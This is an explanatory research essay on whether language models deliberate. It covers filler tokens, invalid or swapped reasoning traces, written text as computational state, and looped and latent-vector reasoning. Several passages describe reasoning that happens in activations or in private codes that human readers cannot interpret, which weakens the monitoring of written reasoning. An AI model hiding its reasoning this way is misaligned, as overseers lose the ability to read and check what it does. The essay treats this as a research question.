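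A written solution lists the sum of every pair, which for these four items are 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. Each sum determines what the third item would have to be, so the model only has to check whether that item is in the list. Twelve items form 220 trios but only 66 pairs. In the filler version, dots replace the written sums, but each dot can still handle one pair. One layer can add the two items, the next can check whether a third item completes the trio, and the final token can check whether there was a match at any dot.

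The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples, half with the sums written out and half with dots. With dots, it was 100% accurate on lists of twelve items. A model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, which was close to guessing, although it made five times as many passes through its training data. With six items, the task was easy enough to learn without dots.

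To test whether the dots' activations held useful results, the team froze all of the model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

The model learned to use dots only if its training also included written solutions that divided the work into independent parts. Trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model without dots. It also failed when the written solutions were serial, checking a trio's second column only if the first had added up to zero, because the computation at one dot can't depend on another dot's result in this way. People's written reasoning usually isn't divided into independent parts.

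Dots let a model do more work in parallel but not more work in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the previous pass computed, so unlike a written result, it can't carry that pass's work back to the first layer. As Pfau and colleagues point out, the theorems about a single pass therefore still apply, provided the number of dots grows only polynomially with the length of the problem.

### Filler and repeated questions in recent models

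Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that many later models do gain, although nobody is known to have trained them for it. Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition math problems. It solved 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and stating the question five times had the same effect. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 46%, so the gain didn't come from the instructions.

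On generated arithmetic problems, the effects were larger and varied more between models.

| Model | Question only | With the numbers 1 to 100 | Question stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 14% | 14% |

Repeating the question can help for a different reason. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a model processes the start of a prompt without access to the end. In a second copy, it can process every word with the whole question available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition helped every model tested, and helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. A gain from repetition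 is therefore weak evidence that a model can compute over meaningless tokens.

Even a gain from true filler may not come from extra computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. They also prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, so those positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied. The model still multiplied more accurately with filler than without it, perhaps because the filler changed how the model distributed its attention.

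GPT-6 Astra also benefits from filler on some tasks. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, 500 filler numbers raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points from 77.1%, and its score on graduate-level science questions by 3.7 points. But ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14.2 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

### What the filler positions hold

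*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal activity of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to solve chains of equations. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, they had to find 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

The researchers could read the intermediate values at the filler positions with the logit lens. To test whether the model used them, they took pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value (81 in the example) and copied the stored keys and values for the dots from one question into the other. This changed DeepSeek's answer in 35% of cases. The model gave the exact answer to the other question in only 6%, but that answer's average rank among the possible next tokens rose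 from 236th to 15th. The model was therefore using question-specific information stored at positions where the text showed only dots.

With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude from a visual comparison on a single task that computing over filler looks more like one ordinary pass spread across the extra positions than like written reasoning.

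Filler helps with a chain of equations even though it adds no serial depth. The calculation has only four steps, far fewer than DeepSeek's 60 layers. The model may fail because it completes a step too late in the network, as happened with two-step questions about facts, and extra positions may give it more chances to complete the step in time.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Dots obviously have no content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested text that looks like detailed reasoning but concerns a different problem. They trained models to find a path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Some of the training text came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and gives each one a score,

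f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It explores the square with the lowest score, adds that square's neighbours to the list, and continues until it reaches the goal. This is deliberation in Sloman's sense, because the algorithm represents possible routes, compares their estimated lengths and selects the most promising. A trace of A\*, which records each square it adds or explores, is a written record of that deliberation.

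The team trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only mazes and solutions. Another also saw the correct A\* trace before each solution. A third saw the traces shuffled, so each maze came with its own solution but another maze's trace. The table shows how often each model found a legal path to the goal.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
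|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. It typically explored squares that the search hadn't reached or that were walls in the maze it was solving. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised its accuracy on the first type of maze to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces, but its traces remained invalid.

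Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid reasoning either. In a separate test, a model trained this way solved only 16% of mazes that needed much longer searches than any in its training data. Barely half of those solutions followed a valid trace.

So a text can have the form of a careful search, and improve the answer, without recording any search of the problem at hand. Why it helps is less clear. In *Position* (2025), the same research group suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may be what matters. Their evidence is that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. The swapped traces may also work as elaborate filler. Because the researchers paired them with mazes at random, training gave the model no reason to put information about the current maze into the trace. Any useful computation during the trace would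 then have to happen in the activations, as with dots. Swapped traces still contain general information about grids, such as which squares are neighbours, so learning to predict them may also have taught the model something about mazes.

### Doubts about applying this to large models

A small network trained only on mazes has never learned what words mean, whereas a large model has been trained on an enormous amount of text in which conclusions follow from the sentences before them. The large model is therefore probably more likely to use the ordinary meaning of what it writes.

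Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with the traces in structured English. They consider the results largely consistent with the first experiment, because the model trained on swapped traces solved 98% of mazes of the type used in training, up from 1.3% before any maze training. But the model trained only on solutions solved 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing. The content of the traces did matter on mazes with long corridors, where correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while accuracy with swapped traces was 76.6%. On the open caves, however, both kinds of trace made the model less accurate than training on solutions alone. The researchers note that Qwen may have learned to solve mazes in its earlier training and needed only to learn the answer format.

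The choice of task may also make it easier for a model to succeed with a useless trace. The answer to a maze is a path, which the model writes one move at a time, so each move can build on the last even if the trace contributes nothing. In the room problem, by contrast, a model that tracks the swaps in writing has to get the current arrangement from its text, and a trace for a different list of swaps would give it the wrong arrangement.

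Experiments on other subjects give mixed results. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested Chem-R, a reasoning model for chemistry. Its reasoning trace often mentions functional groups, the clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts. When the researchers falsified those claims, 7% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 2.3% when they only substituted synonyms. Replacing the whole trace changed about 30% of the answers. Chem-R depends somewhat on its trace, but hardly at all on its claims about functional groups.

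*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used generated school math problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and their only errors were about which quantities depended on which others. The paper warns against concluding that written reasoning doesn't matter, because a model may reason usefully in its activations while writing an invalid trace.

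Valmeekam and colleagues conclude only that reasoning text need not have a meaning people can interpret, and their results are good evidence for this. The results are weak evidence about how often frontier models write text whose meaning they don't use, especially since the content of single sentences changed a reasoning model's answers in experiments by Bogdan and colleagues.

### Text as the state of a computation

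*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model writing reasoning text to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it needn't explain how they worked anything out, and they could write it in a private code.

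More formally, the model applies the same function M to a growing sequence of tokens,

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where S_k is the text after k steps and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. The text is the state of the computation, meaning the information that determines what happens next. The paper illustrates this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The last is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but a list of them doesn't explain the calculation. A program could equally well store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract 10 from each number before using it. Anyone who took that list at face value would be misled, but the program would still get the right answer.

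This explains how text can be necessary for an answer without being an accurate account of it. It doesn't show that models use private codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense, but they leave the question open.

They also describe the tokens as the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. The stored keys and values add no information, because the model could recompute them from the tokens. This is true even of filler, but "state" is a less useful description of filler because the same 25 dots follow every question, so the dots alone can't reveal the value 81. The question and the dots together determine that value, but it exists only in the activations.

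### Deliberation that only the model can read

If the text is state, written reasoning can be a working part of a deliberation that it doesn't describe. Suppose a model has to find which two of 17, 36, 44 and 59 add up to 95, and it stores every sum with 10 added. It writes 86 for 59 and 17, 113 for 59 and 44, and 105 for 59 and 36, then chooses the last pair. The model would have worked out three outcomes, compared each with the target and chosen accordingly, though a reader would think it had made three mistakes and then a lucky guess.

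None of the five criteria requires that anyone but the model can read the store. A definition of deliberation that excluded private codes would have the same fault as the symbolic definition, which excludes a network for holding its plans as vectors. A private code would still have to let the model represent alternatives, combine parts into new descriptions and retrieve them later. Researchers could test this by changing 105 to 106 and seeing whether the model rejected the pair. A private code could also meet the fifth criterion, because the model chooses each token and can use it to carry a result to the next pass. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in special tokens with no human-readable meaning, which could work this way.

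Dots can't meet the fifth criterion because they add no successive steps. Pfau and colleagues' proposed method for 3SUM would partly meet the others, because each dot would hold a candidate pair and the result of testing it, and the answer would depend on those results. But their experiments show only that the dots hold useful information, which may not come from a separate test of each pair. The model also only has to report whether a valid trio exists, not choose between trios. DeepSeek's chains of equations involve no alternatives, so its computation over dots there is reactive.

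The model trained on swapped maze traces is the hardest case to judge. Its text describes a comparison between squares in the wrong maze, so any comparison of routes through the right maze must happen in its activations, either while it writes the trace or while it writes the path. Probes like those Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent could show whether the activations represent alternative routes.

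## Models that loop their layers instead of writing

A looped, or recurrent-depth, model runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so it can take more steps in a row without writing anything. Dots, by contrast, give a model more positions to compute at but no more steps in a row. The Sokoban agent looped its layers on a small scale. In a language model, looping could move work that now happens in written reasoning back inside the forward pass, where people can't read it.

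### A block that reads its own output

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained on about 800 billion tokens. Its forward pass has three stages. Two input layers, P, turn the tokens x into vectors e. A block of four layers, R, then runs r times, each time reading both e and its own previous output. Finally, two output layers, C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

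e = P(x),

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r,

p = C(s_r).

The starting state s₀ is random noise. The block receives e again in every loop, so it still has the original input however much the state has changed. With 32 loops, the model's eight distinct layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 sequential layers of computation.

During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with more or fewer. Even so, in one unsuccessful training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. The final model did improve with more loops.

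| Loops | Recalling science facts (SciQ) | Easier school science (ARC) | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each test. Recall stopped improving after 16 loops, while the model needed at least that many to do noticeably better than chance on the exam questions. Looping also helped when Huginn wrote out its reasoning. On school word problems, it solved none with one loop and 35–42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the answers.

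### Looping at a larger scale

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller models, both called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn's. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers four times. The researchers started with eight loops but switched to four because training was unstable. The larger Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so four loops make 192 layers of computation. On most tests it matched ordinary models two to three times its size, though it had to run every layer four times.

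The next table gives this model's scores on MMLU and, for a version trained to reason in writing, on olympiad problems.

| Loops | MMLU | Olympiad problems, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 (as in training) | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% |

Both scores peak at four loops. The steeper fall on olympiad problems may come from the length of the answers, since a small error at one token can cause errors in every later one.

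It is uncertain whether any widely used model loops its layers as of December 2026. GPT-6 Astra is the main candidate, because Fortune reported that OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that the vast majority of current language models go through their layers only once per token. In October, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) named Huginn, Ouro and ordinary models converted to looping as the recent systems that had brought looping to the scale of language models, in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*. None of the experiments below examined Astra, so they are only an indirect guide to how it works.

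### Returning a vector instead of a token

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, is a different way to reason without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues feed the model's final vector back as its next input instead of a chosen token. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains a related method, CODI, which trains a model so that its vectors at certain steps match those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

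A looped model reruns its layers at one position, whereas each Coconut vector takes up a new position, as a written token does. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups Coconut with pause tokens, a kind of filler, because both lengthen the context. In serial depth, though, Coconut is closer to written reasoning, because each vector feeds the result of a whole pass back into the first layer. A vector can also carry far more information than a written token, which carries about 17 bits.

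A looped model can also pass results from one token to the next without words. Each loop normally stores its own keys and values, which multiplies the memory the model needs (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro solved 78.9% of school word problems whether it kept the keys and values from every loop or only the last while generating text. When it kept only those from the first loop, it solved 18.7%.

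This saving allows greater serial depth because the first loop at a new token now reads results that have already been through four loops at earlier tokens. Each new token can therefore extend the chain of computation by three more runs through the model's 24 layers, or 72 layers, regardless of the token's content. In an ordinary transformer, only the written token can extend the chain in this way.

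### Are there steps inside the loops?

A model that computes 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should reach 6 before 7. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in Huginn. They made it answer immediately, ran 16 loops and decoded the state after each loop into a ranking of possible next tokens. They used 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the final answer were both single digits.

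The intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, with the final answer ranking higher. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most examples, which might mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but don't rule it out. Their results depended heavily on how they decoded the model's state. After the last layer of the block, one method gave digits and another gave words such as "friendships". Huginn was also a poor model for the test because it solved only 19% of the original problems.

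On school word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning, it was 25–38%, depending on the scoring. Looping therefore provided very little of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems.

Smaller models built for the purpose do show intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to follow arrows around a ring of 16 numbered points. The prompt lists the arrows in shuffled order, then gives a starting point and a number of hops. If the arrows lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, the answer for four hops from 3 is 9. Every intermediate point has a known correct value, so the researchers could train a probe to detect each one.

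In a model with two layers and 16 loops, the probes found about one new point per loop in two of three training runs. On an eight-hop question, the model reached the answer by loop 12. A model with eight layers and four loops made several hops in each loop. Ordinary 32-layer models could also learn the task if trained more slowly, but their intermediate points became readable only between layers 26 and 30.

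The researchers then tested whether the model used these points. They took two prompts with the same ring but different starting points and, partway through the loops, copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second. The model then finished the first prompt's walk and gave that prompt's answer. In two of three runs, this worked every time if they copied the state after the second loop or later. In the third run, they had to wait until the sixth loop.

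Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have missed steps in Huginn because they trained no probes. Decoding the small models' states directly into tokens also missed hops, showing every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, while probes found the hops in most runs. But the small models were trained on every number of hops, always with one correct point at each step. Ordinary text doesn't provide this training, so Huginn may not have learned to work this way.

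### Combining facts and running extra loops

Looping also helps a model combine facts it has learned separately. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models on 40,000 invented facts. In training, 5% of these appeared only on their own, never as part of a two-step question. The researchers then asked two-step questions made entirely from these separate facts. An ordinary eight-layer model failed however long it trained. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice, using the same amount of computation, learned to answer them.

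This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation of such failures, since looping sends the bridge entity back through the layers that hold the second fact. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, looping didn't increase the knowledge stored per parameter, which stayed at about two bits, but it improved how well models combined that knowledge. On the longest of a set of nested arithmetic problems, a model that ran its three layers four times scored 92.2%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary 12-layer model.

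Kohli and colleagues also ran models with more loops than they had used in training. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts failed on longer chains when run with eight loops, but followed chains of up to 19 facts when run with more. This is good evidence that the model had learned a procedure it could repeat. Past a certain number of loops, the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer shrank again, an effect the researchers call overthinking. Longer chains were more vulnerable because the lead was smaller to begin with.

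*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports a less gradual change in a looped model trained from the same published recipe. The correct answer took the lead in a single loop, typically the first for one-fact questions and the fourth for chains of nine or ten facts. Decoding the state into tokens never revealed the intermediate entities, though, as with Huginn, probes might have found them.

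Extra loops tend to fail when they produce states unlike those the output layers received in training. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed a step that rescales Ouro's state between loops, accuracy on logic problems with two possible answers fell to zero by the fourth loop because the model stopped giving either answer. Small models trained without this step did at least as well as models trained with it, and better when they ran for more loops than in training.

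### Settling into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues examined what happens when a model keeps looping. Often the state stops changing from one loop to the next, so that the block returns exactly what it received. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point. If the block has three layers B₁, B₂ and B₃, a fixed point X satisfies

B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X.

The three layers still produce three different outputs, but each layer produces the same output in every loop, so the model repeats a cycle.

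The researchers ran four models on school word problems and measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after 128 loops. Huginn, a converted Llama model and a model called Parcae settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Attention patterns repeated from loop to loop. In most of the models, a single loop resembled the sequence of stages that an ordinary model goes through once. A loop may therefore be more like another full reading of the input than the next line of a calculation.

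Geiping and colleagues had seen more variety in Huginn. The state settled at most tokens, but at some it circled or drifted steadily in one direction. It circled, for example, at the "3" in a problem that begins with Claire making a 3 egg omelette. They suggest that drifting could help the model count its loops. They also write that the model "deliberated" more over key parts of a question, but they measured how long the state took to stop changing. Blayney and colleagues found that circling and drifting were rare.

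Once the state reaches a fixed point, more loops won't change it, even if the problem isn't solved. This may be why Huginn's accuracy on word problems levelled off, although Lu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### When to stop

A model that always runs four loops has a fixed limit on its computation per token, like an ordinary transformer. To adapt to the problem, it needs a rule for when to stop. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when its predictions changed by less than a small threshold from one loop to the next. This required no extra training and barely lowered its score on a conversation test, from 5.63 to 5.56. Huginn took about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The moral questions weren't necessarily harder, since the model was writing whole answers and much of the text in a mathematical answer is easy to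 predict.

Ouro learns when to stop. After each loop j, a small added component called a gate gives a probability λⱼ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ),

and the model stops once this passes a threshold that the user sets. With gate values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.1 after the first loop, 0.37 after the second and 0.685 after the third, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after three. By the fourth loop it stops in any case. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue only while another loop noticeably reduced the prediction error.

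On MMLU, this gate reached 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when the model always used four. It also did better than a fixed number of loops with the same average compute, so it must have given extra loops to some questions that benefited from them. Simply stopping when the state changed little came within one or two percentage points of the gate.

Kohli and colleagues give more direct evidence that harder inputs get more loops, because they knew how many facts each question required. Huginn's rule often stopped their model too early, when its prediction had stopped changing but was still uncertain. They therefore let it stop only when the prediction was stable and confident. Under the new rule, the model used more loops on questions that required more facts.

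Learning to stop early can make the later loops less useful. In *LoopFormer* (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026), a model trained with a simple form of early stopping predicted text hardly any better after eight loops than after four. The paper's own model is trained on loop sequences of different lengths, but the user chooses the length.

### Looping is not the same as deliberating

Looping partly meets the fifth criterion, continuing as long as the problem needs. Kohli and colleagues' model runs more loops on longer chains, and can run more than it did in training. But overthinking and fixed points limit this, and Ouro runs at most four loops. The state passed between loops also serves as a temporary store. Sesodia and colleagues' swaps show that later loops read from this state, and that it can hold a different point on the ring without disrupting the rest of the walk.

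The evidence on building structures is mixed. Kohli and colleagues' model can chain together facts it has never combined, which a deliberating system would also have to do. But when Sesodia and colleagues copied a state into a prompt with a different ring of arrows, the model continued the walk along the new arrows in only one of five training runs. In the other four, the state was apparently not a simple record of the current point that the model could use with any ring.

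None of these tasks requires a choice. Following arrows and looking up facts in order are chains of reactions, even if a model repeats the step 16 times and stops at the right moment.

Settling on an answer doesn't require comparison either. To find the square root of 95, one can start with a guess x and keep replacing it with the average of x and 95/x. Starting from 10, this gives 9.75, then about 9.7468, and after that the number hardly changes. The procedure loops, keeps its latest result, takes more steps when more accuracy is needed and ends at a fixed point, but it never compares possible answers. Settling therefore doesn't show whether a system deliberates, since a deliberating system might also settle once it had chosen, as the Sokoban agent did when one route suppressed another.

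### Can one vector hold several options?

Hao and colleagues make the strongest case that reasoning in vectors could involve considering alternatives. They say a Coconut vector can encode several possible next steps, so the model can search breadth-first, extending all of them together instead of committing to one. Geiping and colleagues hoped looping would also allow "deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously".

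One vector can plausibly hold several options. The final vector of any language model gives high scores to several tokens, and sampling discards all but one. Coconut instead passes the whole vector on. Suppose a model is looking for a route from A to an exit, and can go first to B or C. If it reasons in writing, it has to name one. A Coconut vector could favour B slightly and still leave both available to the next pass.

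This alone would not let the model compare them. The next pass might activate every place reachable from B or C, and the pass after that every place reachable from those. The exit would become active if any route led to it. The model could then correctly output that there is a way out without tracking whether the route began with B or C. To choose between B and C by their outcomes, it would have to connect the exit with the option that led there. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that need a lot of search, but it could have done so with or without making that connection.

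The evidence against a search of this kind in looped models is indirect. Sesodia and colleagues' probes often found more than one point in the state at once, but these were the current point and earlier ones that took about two more loops to fade. So finding several items in a vector doesn't show that they are rival options. In Huginn, the numbers that rose together were an intermediate result and the final answer, which aren't rivals either. Geiping and colleagues also found that Huginn's state followed similar paths from different random starting points, which suggests that it doesn't use that randomness to try different options. But the tasks in these experiments, arithmetic and rings of arrows, offer no real alternatives to choose between, so they could not have revealed a search even in a model capable of one.

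A map with branches would allow a better test. Researchers could change only the information in a model's state about where C leads, and see whether the model switched from C to B.

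## The model and its transcript as one deliberating system

A model that reasons in writing writes out its alternatives, so anyone can read them without decoding a vector. But the reasoning is then split between the network and the text, so it is less clear what is deliberating. One answer is that only the two together deliberate.

### Making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8

In the 24 game, a player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Suppose a reasoning model gets 4, 7, 8 and 8 and writes the following:

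1. 8 + 8 = 16, and 16 + 7 = 23. Adding the 4 gives 27 and subtracting it gives 19, so this doesn't work.
2. 4 × 7 = 28 and 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Subtracting gives 27, which is too high.
3. Take the 1 from the 7 before multiplying: 7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

The model answers 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8), which is correct. Trying every possible expression would have taken far longer, because the numbers can go in 12 orders, with 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways of placing the brackets. That makes 3,840 expressions, though many are equivalent.

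Forward passes generate every token, so they generate each proposed step. But the steps they generate depend on the transcript. For example, the third attempt reuses 8 ÷ 8 = 1 from the second.

Evaluation also involves both the model and the transcript. Once the model has written 27, the next pass alone can easily compare it with the 24 in the prompt and give a high probability to words such as "too high". But that pass has a total to compare only because earlier passes worked out 28 and 1 and the model wrote them down.

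The transcript provides most of the storage, holding the attempts and the verdicts on them alongside the stored keys and values. No forward pass has to rank the three attempts, because each verdict is about a single attempt and the model answers with the one that passed.

| Criterion | One forward pass | Passes and transcript together |
|---|---|---|
| Represents possibilities | Perhaps the next step or two | Yes, as written attempts |
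| Compares alternatives | Checks one total against 24 | Yes, by checking several attempts against 24 |
| Builds structures to suit the task | Adds one token | Yes |
| Keeps them in a temporary store | Adds to the stored keys and values | Yes, in the text and the stored keys and values |
| Continues as long as the problem needs | No | Yes, up to the token limit |

The second and third attempts show why the text counts as structured. They contain the same numbers and operations, but 4 × 7 − 8 ÷ 8 equals 27 and 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) equals 24.

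The model selects among its attempts by judging them all against the same target, even if it never compares them with one another. A chess player selects in the same way when he rejects two moves and plays the first one that wins.

The middle column assumes that the model doesn't know the answer before it starts to write.

### Quick steps and a working memory

One view attributes deliberation to the loop formed by the model and its transcript, in which the weights compute each step and the transcript serves as memory. Kaj Sotala gives a similar account of human thought in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. Keith Stanovich, who coined the terms System 1 and System 2, later dropped them as misleading. He and his colleague Evans now define "Type 2" processing as the use of working memory for hypothetical reasoning. This involves copying a mental representation and experimenting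 on the copy. For example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without coming to believe that the apple has fallen.

Sotala adds that Type 2 processing consists largely of automatic, Type 1 steps. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might start with 10 × 24 = 240, which comes almost automatically, and hold 240 in working memory while working out the rest. Someone counting the letter "a" on a page also compares letters automatically, recognising each "a" without effort and adding one to a running count.

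In the 24 puzzle, calculating 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and judging that 27 is too high are the quick steps, and the transcript is the working memory. The transcript also separates the hypothetical from the actual, because a model can write an attempt in its reasoning without giving it as its answer.

In Sotala's account, people have some components that serve only Type 2 processing, including rules that select which automatic process to run next, whereas a language model uses the same weights to select an operation and to carry it out. This makes the comparison inexact, but it doesn't count against the loop view, because the definition of deliberation concerns what a system does, not how many parts it uses.

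In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that chain-of-thought models do something at least analogous to thinking out loud, where the steps a person speaks feed back into their reasoning.

### Otto's notebook and the Scrabble tray

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that thinking can include things outside the head. Under their test, which philosophers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something that we would readily call part of such a process when it happens in the head.

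Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally, but only about 300 with a button, including the time needed to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. Scrabble players rearrange their tiles to help them think of words, and Clark and Chalmers count this rearranging as part of thought, not action. A failed attempt at the Game of 24 is useful in the same way, because writing it out shows the model that it fails.

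In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as a person with a healthy memory would have.

Four features make this a clear case for them:

- Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
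- He can easily get at what it contains.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

A transcript has the first two features, constant presence and easy access, at least as clearly as the notebook does, because it is part of the input to every pass. It has the third, automatic endorsement, only partly, since reasoning models often question what they have written. It is doubtful that the transcript has the fourth, past conscious endorsement, because nothing here shows that a model consciously accepts anything. Clark and Chalmers are unsure that a belief requires this last feature.

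But these features are meant to identify standing beliefs. A deliberating system has to be able to reject what it has stored, so a model treating its own text as doubtful is no reason to exclude the transcript from its deliberation.

### What recent writers take the thinker to be

Philosophers of language models disagree about which system to examine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory thread, not with the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. This fits the loop view well, because the thread includes the text that the loop builds on.

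Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, hold that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, without rationality. This claim is compatible with the loop view if it applies only to single steps, since "27" can trigger "too high" by association and the transcript can still organize such steps into a search. The two views conflict if the claim covers everything the model does in writing, because a search that drops failed attempts and keeps the successful one is more than a train of associations.

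*"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* argues that research on whether written reasoning is faithful has made little attempt to define reasoning or distinguish rational inference from other ways of reaching a decision. The same criticism applies to claims about deliberation. Kim, Evans and Lai (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, attribute the success of reasoning models to a simulated debate among different perspectives rather than to longer computation alone. If they are right, and the debate affects the answer, much of the comparison between these perspectives takes place across the text.

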